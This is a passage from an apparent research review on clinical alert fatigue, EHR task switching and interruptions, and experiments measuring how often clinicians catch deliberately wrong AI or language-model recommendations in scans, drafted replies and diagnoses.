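In the same data, prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the records showed no earlier dose. They overrode 98.9% of alerts about milder reactions and 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening ones. If they were weighing each alert on its merits, these rates ought to differ more. Perhaps nearly all the alerts were irrelevant, including those about dangerous reactions. Or perhaps the prescribers had stopped looking, and were right most of the time because the alerts were so poor. Masud and colleagues take this second possibility seriously, and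 a log of clicks cannot rule it out.

The override reasons are not clear evidence of what an override means either. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%, followed by "Chart Review: No action", at 29.1%. Prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" for about 0.5%, although many of the patients had already taken the drug. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the menu's default.

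### How many alerts, and how much time

Elias and colleagues measured how long interruptive alerts stayed open before clinicians clicked to close them. Over 17 months, 3,796 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at Duke received about 1.2 million alerts, or 72,155 a month. Together they spent nearly 100 hours a month with an alert open.

The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent 49 seconds on those for hospital patients and 28 seconds on those for outpatients, but the busiest 5% averaged 169 alerts and about 13 minutes a month. Elias and colleagues conclude that lost time is unlikely to explain alert fatigue, and suspect that the interruption itself causes it. They stopped timing when the alert box closed, so their figures leave out any time clinicians needed to find their place again.

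It also leaves out drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, which the researchers could not time accurately. Clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study received far more alerts than Duke's median, typically over 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, or more than 400 alerts a month. At 3.6 seconds each, the median for outpatient alerts at Duke, these alerts would take about 26 minutes a month.

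How quickly clinicians close alerts may be more informative than how many they close. Clinicians closed 67% of hospital alerts in under three seconds. They took a median of about two seconds on alerts that needed one click and seven seconds on those that required a typed or menu answer, though some of the extra time must have been spent typing. Patient-safety alerts stayed open longer than others (5.2 seconds against 2.6), which suggests that clinicians notice the difference, but these alerts were also rarer and more likely to require an answer.

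Duke introduced two new outpatient alerts during the study, one of them about uncontrolled blood pressure. Clinicians spent a median of ten seconds on the blood pressure alert in each of the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. Their attention may have faded, or it could equally be that they had learned what the alert contained and no longer needed to read it.

### Overload against desensitization

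A fall in response time is ambiguous, but acceptance rates can help distinguish overload from desensitization. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The data ran from January 2010 to June 2013 and included about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines, cancer screening or diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

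No accepted measure of overload existed, so the researchers made their own from the EHR. They measured the amount of work by each clinician's patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and the number of illnesses the clinician's patients had. They could not check a million alerts by hand for relevance, so they used repetition as a stand-in, counting an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts.

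The results for reminders partly fit overload. After adjustment for the other measures, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in a clinician's acceptance rate, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% fall. Clinicians with sicker patients also seemed to accept fewer reminders, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance in the full model. The number of visits and the number of patients made no difference.

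Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and the median clinician accepted none, so a heavier workload could hardly lower the rate further. The associations with repetition and with sicker patients ran in the same direction as for reminders, but neither remained significant after adjustment. The clearest difference was between nurse practitioners, who accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, and doctors, who accepted 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

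To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder, showed an early peak and then a decline, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Two others rose slowly before falling, and three showed no clear pattern.

Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians who got them already received thousands a year. However, an older study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. So desensitization may occur with some alerts and not others.

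The evidence for overload has problems too. The study compared clinicians' yearly averages, so it cannot show that a particular doctor accepted fewer alerts on a hectic afternoon. Visits per year are also a crude measure of pressure, because a part-time clinician with few visits a year may be just as rushed in each one. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what overload would predict. The researchers suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this result.

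Low acceptance may also be a cause of high reminder counts rather than a result of them. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a blood test, nobody does the test, and the reminder is likely to come back at the next visit. A clinician who accepts few reminders would therefore accumulate more of them, and more repeats, without being overloaded. The repeats do show how persistent a first decision can be. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode its later appearances 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted it the first time.

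Better evidence for overload comes from a small chart review, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, that separated appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Of the factors it examined, only the number of less important alerts arriving at the same time was associated with inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts.

### Measuring fatigue itself

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors and other prescribers to learn how researchers decide that alert fatigue is present. Only one review had an operational definition, meaning a stated rule for telling whether fatigue exists, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts fired, ten reported override rates, and three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

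The number of alerts is a poor measure of fatigue because it may be one of the causes. Override rates are also imperfect, because they depend on the quality of the alerts as well as the state of the clinician. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a 2018 review, reports that clinicians at two large academic centres overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Either growing fatigue or worsening alerts could explain the increase.

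Ray and colleagues propose a different measure, a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal pressure. They present it as a hypothesis to be tested. It is a clear improvement on the override rate, but its usefulness depends heavily on how a hospital calculates it. In an invented example, one doctor receives 40 alerts that deserve action in each of three months.

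| | First month | More false alerts | Doctor also fatigued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Alerts that deserve action | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, acted on | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| False alerts acted on | 6 | 36 | 8 |
| Override rate | 58% | 82% | 92% |
| Appropriate responses, all alerts | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Appropriate responses, alerts that deserve action | 90% | 90% | 60% |

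Between the first and second months the override rate jumps from 58% to 82% because the software gets worse, while the doctor remains exactly as good at telling the alerts apart. In the third month the doctor starts closing alerts without much thought and misses 16 real problems instead of four. The overall rate of appropriate responses still rises, because most alerts are false and dismissing them is correct, so the damage appears only in the last row. Ray and colleagues' measure would therefore need separate figures for alerts that deserve action and alerts that do not.

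A study of alert fatigue would need a baseline from before the fatigue began, which is difficult to find in a hospital where staff have had the same alerts for ten years. If clinicians already accept fewer than 1% of drug alerts, as in the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied, a further decline would be almost impossible to detect. Someone would also have to judge the alerts month after month, and most studies have not done this even once.

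Comparing override rates across types of alert may also help show whether fatigue is the cause. Ray and colleagues argue that similar rates for every type would point to fatigue, while a high rate of bad overrides for one type could mean that clinicians misjudge that danger or that its alert is badly designed. If clinicians misunderstand a warning, the hospital should explain the danger better, since making the alert fire less often may lose true alerts. But this comparison depends on how fatigue is defined. The 2018 allergy review quotes a definition in which a doctor tires of a *particular* type of alert after seeing it repeatedly, and that kind of fatigue would also make override rates differ between types.

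## Activity logs and direct observation: how divided clinicians' attention is

An alert log starts when the alert appears, so it cannot show whether the doctor was focused on one chart beforehand or had just finished a phone call. To find out, some researchers reconstruct the working day from the EHR's audit log, a record of who opened what and when. Others follow clinicians around the hospital and write down each thing they do.

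### From clicks to attention switches

American hospitals keep audit logs to comply with privacy law. Each entry must include at least the user, the type of action, the patient's record number and the time. To count attention switches, a researcher puts one clinician's entries in time order, labels each with a patient or a kind of work, and counts how often the label changes.

Gaps between log entries are hard to interpret because the log registers clicks, so a doctor who reads a report for four minutes leaves the same trace as one who walks away. Researchers therefore choose a length of gap beyond which they assume the clinician has stopped using the EHR. Xia, Lew and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, chose five minutes. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*,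 chose one minute. Lieu, Warton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Attention Switching and Duration of Electronic Inbox Work*, chose 45 seconds for most actions but allowed up to 120 seconds before a doctor sent a reply to a patient, because the log does not register typing.

Suppose a doctor clicks in one patient's chart at 10:00, in a second patient's at 10:03 and in the first patient's again at 10:10, with no clicks in between. Under the five-minute rule, the doctor has spent three minutes in the EHR and switched patients once. The return to the first chart doesn't count as a switch because it came after a seven-minute gap. Under either of the shorter rules, the same clicks count as no EHR time. A hospital comparing its figures with published ones therefore needs to check which rule each used.

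### Inboxes and message conversations

Lieu and colleagues studied 1,275 primary care doctors at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California during March 2018. They sorted every second into inbox work, other EHR work or time away from the EHR, and counted each move into or out of the inbox as a switch. Opening a chart or placing an order while answering a message did not count. Over 19,395 full working days, the doctors averaged 79 switches and 64 minutes of inbox work a day. That comes to about 40 visits to the inbox a day, averaging a little over a minute and a half each.

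Doctors who received more messages switched more often. For each of four types of message, a doctor at the 75th percentile for volume made three to five more switches a day than one at the 25th. Differences in the doctor's age, sex and number of patients were associated with only one to three more. Lieu and colleagues conclude that switching depends more on circumstances than on the individual doctor. Doctors who often opened the same message several times spent less time on their inboxes than those who seldom did (about 62 minutes a day compared with 66), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. So going through messages in several passes does not always waste time. A doctor may sensibly glance at everything, deal with the urgent results and leave the rest for later.

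Hospital staff now send each other many text messages inside the EHR. Xia and colleagues studied 3,232 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at 14 hospitals in Missouri and Illinois, over 50,027 working days in early 2023. On the median day, a clinician spent 307 minutes in the EHR and switched between patients' charts 107 times, or roughly once every three minutes of EHR time.

The researchers then compared days with no overlapping message conversations to days when two or more ran at once.

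| Most conversations at once | Extra EHR time (minutes a day) | Extra switches between patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 20 | 15 |
| Three | 38 | 27 |
| Four or more | 55 | 42 |

Relative to the medians, four or more conversations were associated with about 18% more time in the EHR and 39% more switches, so the switches also came closer together. The association was strongest for doctors in training, who had up to 82 extra minutes and 62 extra switches.

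Xia and colleagues treated a conversation as active from the clinician's first message of the day to the last, so a question at 9 a.m. and a thank-you at 4 p.m. make a seven-hour conversation. The measure therefore counts open threads, whether or not anyone is thinking about them. The analysis adjusts for the number of messages and patients, but not for how ill the patients were. A very sick patient could produce more threads, more time in the chart and more switching, even if the threads didn't cause the extra chart time or switching.

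### What observers count

Observers can record conversations, telephone calls and trips down the corridor, which do not appear in audit logs. In *Characterizing Multitasking and Workflow Fragmentation in Electronic Health Records* (2021), trained observers followed 15 clinicians (ten resident doctors and five physician assistants) in one emergency department for 58.7 hours. They used a tablet program to record separately what each clinician was doing, where, and whom they were talking to. The clinicians changed task 1.4 times a minute, or 1.9 times when the count included the start and end of conversations that overlapped with other work.

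Similar rates seem to hold in other acute settings. *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records* (Olakotan, Samuriwo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 studies, reports 1.5 switches a minute in acute care, 1.4 in emergency departments, 1.3 in intensive care and 0.9 in outpatient clinics. The review cites the emergency department study for all four rates, though that study observed only emergency departments. The other three probably come from an earlier paper by the same research team, which covered all four settings.

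The number of task switches observers count depends on how they record multitasking. Henreid and colleagues had one observer follow 20 emergency doctors for 150 hours and assign each moment to a single dominant task. When a doctor talked on the telephone while using the computer, the observer alternated between recording the two, which would show up as rapid switching. An observer who recorded tasks and conversations on separate tracks would log the same behaviour as one task and one conversation. Comparisons are safer when the method stays the same, as in *Emergency Physician Task Switching Increases*, where tasks per minute rose from 1.7 to 1.9 after a hospital introduced a commercial EHR.

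Interruptions are much rarer than switches. In *Emergency Physician Use of Cognitive Strategies to Manage Interruptions* (2017), observers watched 18 senior emergency doctors for two hours each and counted 12.5 interruptions an hour. An older study, Westbrook and colleagues' *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* (2010), found 6.6 an hour. A rate of 1.4 switches a minute is 84 an hour, so even if each of 12.5 interruptions caused two switches, one away from the task and one back, interruptions would account for fewer than a third of the switches. This comparison is rough because the numbers come from different departments, but most switching in emergency care appears to be part of doctors' ordinary work.

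Nurses may be interrupted more often while working in the record. Shan, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, observed 145 nurses on medical and surgical wards in one Chinese teaching hospital, each for one shift. They counted 2,871 interruptions, or 14 per hour of EHR tasks, including the time nurses spent dealing with the interruptions. An average shift had 85 minutes of EHR tasks by this definition, but only about 33 minutes of actual work on the record, which makes the rate about 36 per hour of actual work. The researchers think the rate is high because staff treat record-keeping as a nurse's least urgent task.

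### Where the switches come from

Moy, Hobensack and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the perceived role of electronic health records and workflow fragmentation*, note that fragmentation has no standard definition. They classify switches by whether they happen between the EHR and other work, between two EHR tasks, or within one task. Knowing why switches happen is more useful for designing a review screen. Another person may interrupt the clinician, the clinician may choose to turn to something else, or the software may force a switch because the necessary information is on another screen.

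Other people cause most of the outside interruptions. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *New study offers tips for physicians to better manage interruptions* (2017) reports that, for the 18 emergency doctors, staff interrupting in person accounted for 87%, telephone calls for 9%, and a leftover category that included pagers and devices for 2.5%. Nearly half (44.5%) came while the doctor was working on a computer. The doctors switched to the new task immediately in 75% of cases and postponed or refused it in fewer than 2%.

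Self-chosen switches are harder to count because, as Lieu and colleagues acknowledge, an audit log cannot distinguish them from interruptions. A doctor who leaves the inbox to answer a knock at the door produces the same entries as one who leaves it out of boredom. An observer is more likely to be able to tell the two apart. Shan and colleagues attributed 13% of interruptions to the nurses themselves, compared with 36% to other nurses and 27% to patients.

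Switches forced by scattered information are the least measured. Lieu and colleagues did not count moves between screens within a task, and Xia and colleagues counted only moves between patients. In the nursing study, technical faults and "information impediments" made up just 4% of interruptions, but an observer looking for interruptions would miss routine movement between screens. When the researchers talked to the nurses afterwards, the nurses complained mainly about information overload and conflicting information.

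Olakotan and colleagues report that laboratory results, scans and notes may sit in separate modules. They also describe a system in which a doctor looking for the last primary care visit had to sift through a run of physical therapy notes, because the software filed everything by title and date. One study they reviewed traced the order in which clinicians opened screens for 66 patients. For 32 of those patients, the sequence was unique. A designer therefore cannot put an explanation on one screen and assume that every clinician will open it next.

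None of this research tested an explanation panel, but it suggests how one could affect interruptions and task switching. A panel cannot stop a colleague from coming to the desk. A panel that opens by itself adds another outside interruption, and one that waits for a click adds a self-chosen switch each time someone uses it. Lou, Lew and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians*, suggest holding messages until a natural break, such as when a doctor closes a chart. A panel that opens by itself could also wait for such a break if it contains nothing urgent, which may make it less disruptive.

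A panel can help most by reducing forced switches. The rule-based explanation that Brown and colleagues produced for one deteriorating patient cited lactate, delivered oxygen, breathing rate and heart rate. To check these, a reviewer might have to open the laboratory results, then the vital signs, and then return to the recommendation. A panel that showed the four values with their times and recent trends would make those switches unnecessary, but if it only named the inputs, the reviewer would have to look up the values elsewhere.

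Fewer switches are not always better, though, because leaving the recommendation to look at the chart is a large part of independent review. A reviewer who stays in the panel would look focused in an audit log and would see the inputs that influenced the model, but might miss the nurse's note that the patient had just climbed the stairs.

### Whether switching causes errors

Few papers on fragmentation have measured errors, though many say that it endangers patients. Lieu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both tested only time and switching, and cite earlier research for the danger to patients. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found that only one had directly examined task errors. They conclude that nobody has established a causal link to patient harm, and note that some interruptions bring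 information a clinician urgently needs.

The exception is Westbrook, Raban and Walter's *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the researchers shadowed 36 emergency doctors for 120 hours. A pharmacist checked all the doctors' medication orders for procedural errors, such as a missing unit, and clinical errors, such as a drug unsuitable for the patient's disease. Interruptions, multitasking and poor sleep were each associated with significantly more prescribing errors, and a good working memory gave some protection. This is stronger evidence than most because someone other than the observer judged the orders, although the interruptions were not random.

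Shan and colleagues also recorded 158 errors, including near misses. The nurses corrected 68% of these themselves. Nurses who switched tasks more made slightly more errors, but the correlation was only 0.18, so switching accounted for about 3% of the variation in errors between nurses. The definition of an error was broad enough to include a slow log-in, and the same observer watched for both interruptions and errors.

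Lou and colleagues searched audit logs for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then, within the next ten, placed for a different patient. This pattern, called retract-and-reorder, usually means the clinician had the wrong chart open. It occurred on 295 of 75,546 working days. The odds were 10% higher on days with 61 messages than on days with none (95% confidence interval 1% to 20%), or about four more affected days in every 10,000. The researchers adjusted for the number of patients and orders, but acknowledge that heavy messaging may simply be a sign of a hard day.

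Their data came from the same 14 hospitals and three months as those of Xia and colleagues, but the two sets of results are not easy to reconcile. Doctors in training had the largest increase in chart switching when they handled several conversations at once. If switching were the main way messages led to wrong-patient orders, these doctors should also have had the clearest increase in errors. Their errors did not clearly increase (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.12), while senior doctors, who sent and received the fewest messages, had the largest increase. Lou and colleagues suggest that frequent users may get better at handling the interruptions.

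The method also finds only the errors that clinicians notice within minutes, because an order that stays on the wrong patient leaves no such pattern. If distraction makes clinicians worse at catching their own errors, the count could fall even as the real number of errors rises.

Experiments can control for factors that activity logs cannot, and at least two studies have not found the expected harm from interruptions. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interrupting doctors had no demonstrable effect on their diagnoses. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* is more relevant to answering alerts because it tested performance on the interrupting task. Emergency doctors listening to a medical student present a case had to stop and check a heart tracing for signs of a heart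 attack. Switching tasks was not associated with how accurately they read the tracing. A simulation may be less demanding than a real shift, so these results do not rule out harm from interruptions. But the evidence of harm is stronger for slips in entering orders than for mistakes in judgement, and catching a wrong recommendation depends mostly on judgement.

To study that directly, researchers would need to know what the reviewer was attending to when the recommendation appeared. An audit log might show that a doctor opened an explanation and clicked again 15 seconds later. In that time the doctor could have read every line, answered a nurse, or stared at the text while thinking about another patient. An observer in the room could see whether a nurse interrupted, and an eye tracker could record where the doctor looked, but neither could show whether the doctor had weighed the advice.

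## Experiments: whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

Researchers can test whether doctors weigh a recommendation by giving them a wrong one. They start with cases whose right answers they already know, attach advice to each, and make some of the advice wrong without telling the doctors which. Then they count how often the doctors reach the right answer despite wrong advice.

The meaning of that count depends on the comparison. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right on their own, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Their accuracy is 35 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, but only 20 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 15 are the benefit they would have gained from correct advice. To separate the two, a study must also test people with no advice, and some of the best-known studies did not.

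### Wrong suggestions on scans

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, which records how suspicious the image looks. A supposed new AI product suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

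Of those 12, the average inexperienced radiologist got two or three right and the average very experienced one got five or six. The researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. The wrong suggestions probably caused much of the fall, since it is hard to believe that radiologists who got 80% right with correct suggestions would get only 20% right alone, but the study did not measure how much.

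In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with AI and once without, and some of the AI's findings were false.

| Correct readings | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
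| Mammograms, correct suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Same brain scans, false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The brain-scan figures are the share of readings in which the reader rated the scan unremarkable, and each is based on only 30 readings. False findings badly misled the inexperienced readers but made no difference to the very experienced ones. In the mammography study, by contrast, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images right.

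Two other small studies also found that experience helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases. Residents at the higher level of training had less than a tenth the odds of automation bias. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The published percentages work out to only ten decisions with wrong advice, four by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians.

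Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested ten breast-screening readers on 60 cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 news report. The readers first worked alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The tool's errors were real, but the researchers chose cases with many of them, including 14 cancers the tool missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

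False marks on healthy breasts did not have the same harmful effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it. Both results would fit readers who demand more evidence before calling a woman back when using the tool, which in signal detection terms means a higher criterion and not necessarily a lower d′.

Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less carefully at the cancers the tool had missed. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds, down from 0.56. Those drops of about 4% to 6% seem too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have changed their judgement more than their gaze, though they could have skipped a region without much effect on the average for the whole image.

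Chen's team recommends that manufacturers tune their tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. The team also warns against adding marks, because readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. These aims conflict for any given model, because lowering its threshold to miss fewer cancers also adds marks.

### Drafted replies with mistakes in them

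In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation published in 2025 in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors. One had a typing error, in a medicine's name according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Another gave outdated Covid vaccination advice, and a third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

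In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis, and only one doctor caught all four faulty drafts. Biro and Ratwani mention no time limit, so it is unclear whether the doctors felt hurried.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, four or more must have edited the draft without correcting it. A hospital that treats edited drafts as properly reviewed would therefore miss some dangerous messages.

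Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use, so asking for their opinions would not have revealed the mistakes. Medical Economics quotes the researchers as suggesting that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. But the simulation cannot show that the drafts caused the mistakes, because it had no group that wrote replies from scratch. Some of the doctors might have missed the signs of ketoacidosis without a draft.

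Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as drug names, so that doctors check them. This could help doctors catch a misspelled drug name. It would do little in the case of the child with ketoacidosis, because the critical words were missing from the draft.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Researchers have also run randomised trials in which doctors could consult a language model when making a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors had access to the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors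 into the advice on three of the six cases.

About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Three doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the answers for diagnosis, use of evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

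These scores do not measure missed errors directly, but they allow a rough estimate of the errors' effect. Only half the cases had wrong advice. If the errors did not affect scores on the other half, the adjusted loss on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. The effect may have been larger among doctors who read the advice, since those who never opened it presumably lost nothing.

Some of the 14-point loss may reflect the help the control group got from correct advice, rather than harm from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If a strong model's advice raises doctors' scores by only two points, wrong advice caused most of the loss. But the two trials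 used different doctors and cases, and doctors who had taken the AI course may have benefited more from good advice.

The 2025 trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial therefore does not show that training is ineffective, although some readers take it that way.

The problem may not be limited to AI. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers presented identical wrong advice as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell about equally in both cases. The term "automation bias" may therefore be too narrow for some of these results, since a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis has reason to listen to anyone who seems knowledgeable.

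### Time pressure and workload

None of these experiments varied time pressure or workload. The Pakistani trial's registration, as MedPath reproduces it, lists busy clinics and long shifts as factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial tested neither. The nearest evidence is that mammograms with many marks took longer to read, but those cases may simply have been harder.

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even when they aren't rushed. The doctors in the trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, enough time to check the advice against the symptoms and look something up, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. At Duke, clinicians closed most hospital alerts in under three seconds, which is barely enough time to read a sentence. We can only guess from this evidence how much worse review becomes as the time shrinks from minutes to seconds.

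### Warning people that the software makes mistakes

After the mammography study, Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, that it might help to show users how probable each output is, teach them how the system reasons and make them feel accountable for their decisions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested a simpler measure, a plain warning, in three experiments, none of them with clinicians.

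Participants imagined they were doctors looking for an invented disease in invented tissue samples. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the answer depended on which colour was more common. Participants had to pass a practice round before classifying 60 samples with a simulated AI's recommendation above each one, then 25 without the AI. The AI misclassified ten of the 60, all of which had the same narrow majority of one colour.

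In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students were told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about accuracy. In the second, half of the 198 people recruited online read a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| What participants learned about errors | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples, AI off |
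|---|---|---|
| Students: nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Students: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Students: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Online recruits: nothing | about 30% | about 28% |
| Online recruits: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |

Among the students, the only clear difference between groups was in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, where those told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those told nothing. The uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more over time. When asked afterwards, they estimated that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, so knowing roughly how often the program failed evidently did not help them recognize when to doubt it.

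The warnings did not make people reject more of the correct advice. That is encouraging, but the task was easy, and anyone who doubted a recommendation could find the answer by looking at the picture. A doctor who doubts a risk score may have to read the chart, examine the patient or order a test, and may end up rejecting a good recommendation. The third experiment, with 243 online recruits, added a group that had no AI. Participants who had the AI still made more errors than this group, even with a warning.

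A warning can also be specific to each case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 doctors with AI training on six written cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged the judgements of three other language models to produce each rating. Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

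This is better evidence for clinical use than the tissue-sample experiments, because the participants were doctors and the cases were medical. It doesn't show which cue helped, because the same doctors saw both. The lights could help more than a general warning, since a busy reviewer can use them to decide which recommendations to spend time on.

But the planted errors may have made the lights look better than they would be in practice. The researchers inserted those errors, so the other models were not particularly likely to make them too. When a language model makes its own mistake, another model trained on similar text may make the same one, and the doctor would then see a green light beside wrong advice.

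### How the experiments differ from practice

Errors appeared in 17% of the recommendations in Vicente and Matute's experiments, 22% of the drafted messages, 30% of the main mammography set and half the cases in both language-model trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammography rate as far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Such a high rate exaggerates the total damage from wrong advice. If wrong advice lowers the score by 28 points on each case where it appears, the average score falls by 14 points when half the cases contain wrong advice, but by only 1.4 points when 5% do.

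Experiments probably understate the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the rare-target effect applies to advice as well as to images, doctors will miss a larger share of bad drafts when one in 200 is bad than when four in 18 are. Participants who notice an obvious mistake early may also check the rest more carefully. The mammography study partly offset this by opening with ten correct suggestions.

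But real error rates are not always low. Biro and Ratwani also tested two ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. Of 44 draft notes, 31 contained errors. There were 127 errors in all, most commonly omissions. For software like that, four faulty drafts in 18 would not be unrealistically many.

The sessions were also short. Vicente and Matute's online participants finished in about 14 minutes, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial had little more than an hour. Over months of use, clinicians might learn where a program tends to fail, but only if someone tells them about its failures. They would then miss fewer errors than these experiments suggest. Without such feedback, reliance seems more likely to grow with use, as it did within 60 samples among the uninformed students.

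Long use may also erode the skill that review depends on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the introduction and in 22.4% of unaided colonoscopies during the three months afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, and other changes could explain the drop. If AI caused it, an experiment that tests newly recruited readers in a single session would overstate how well human review will work a year later.

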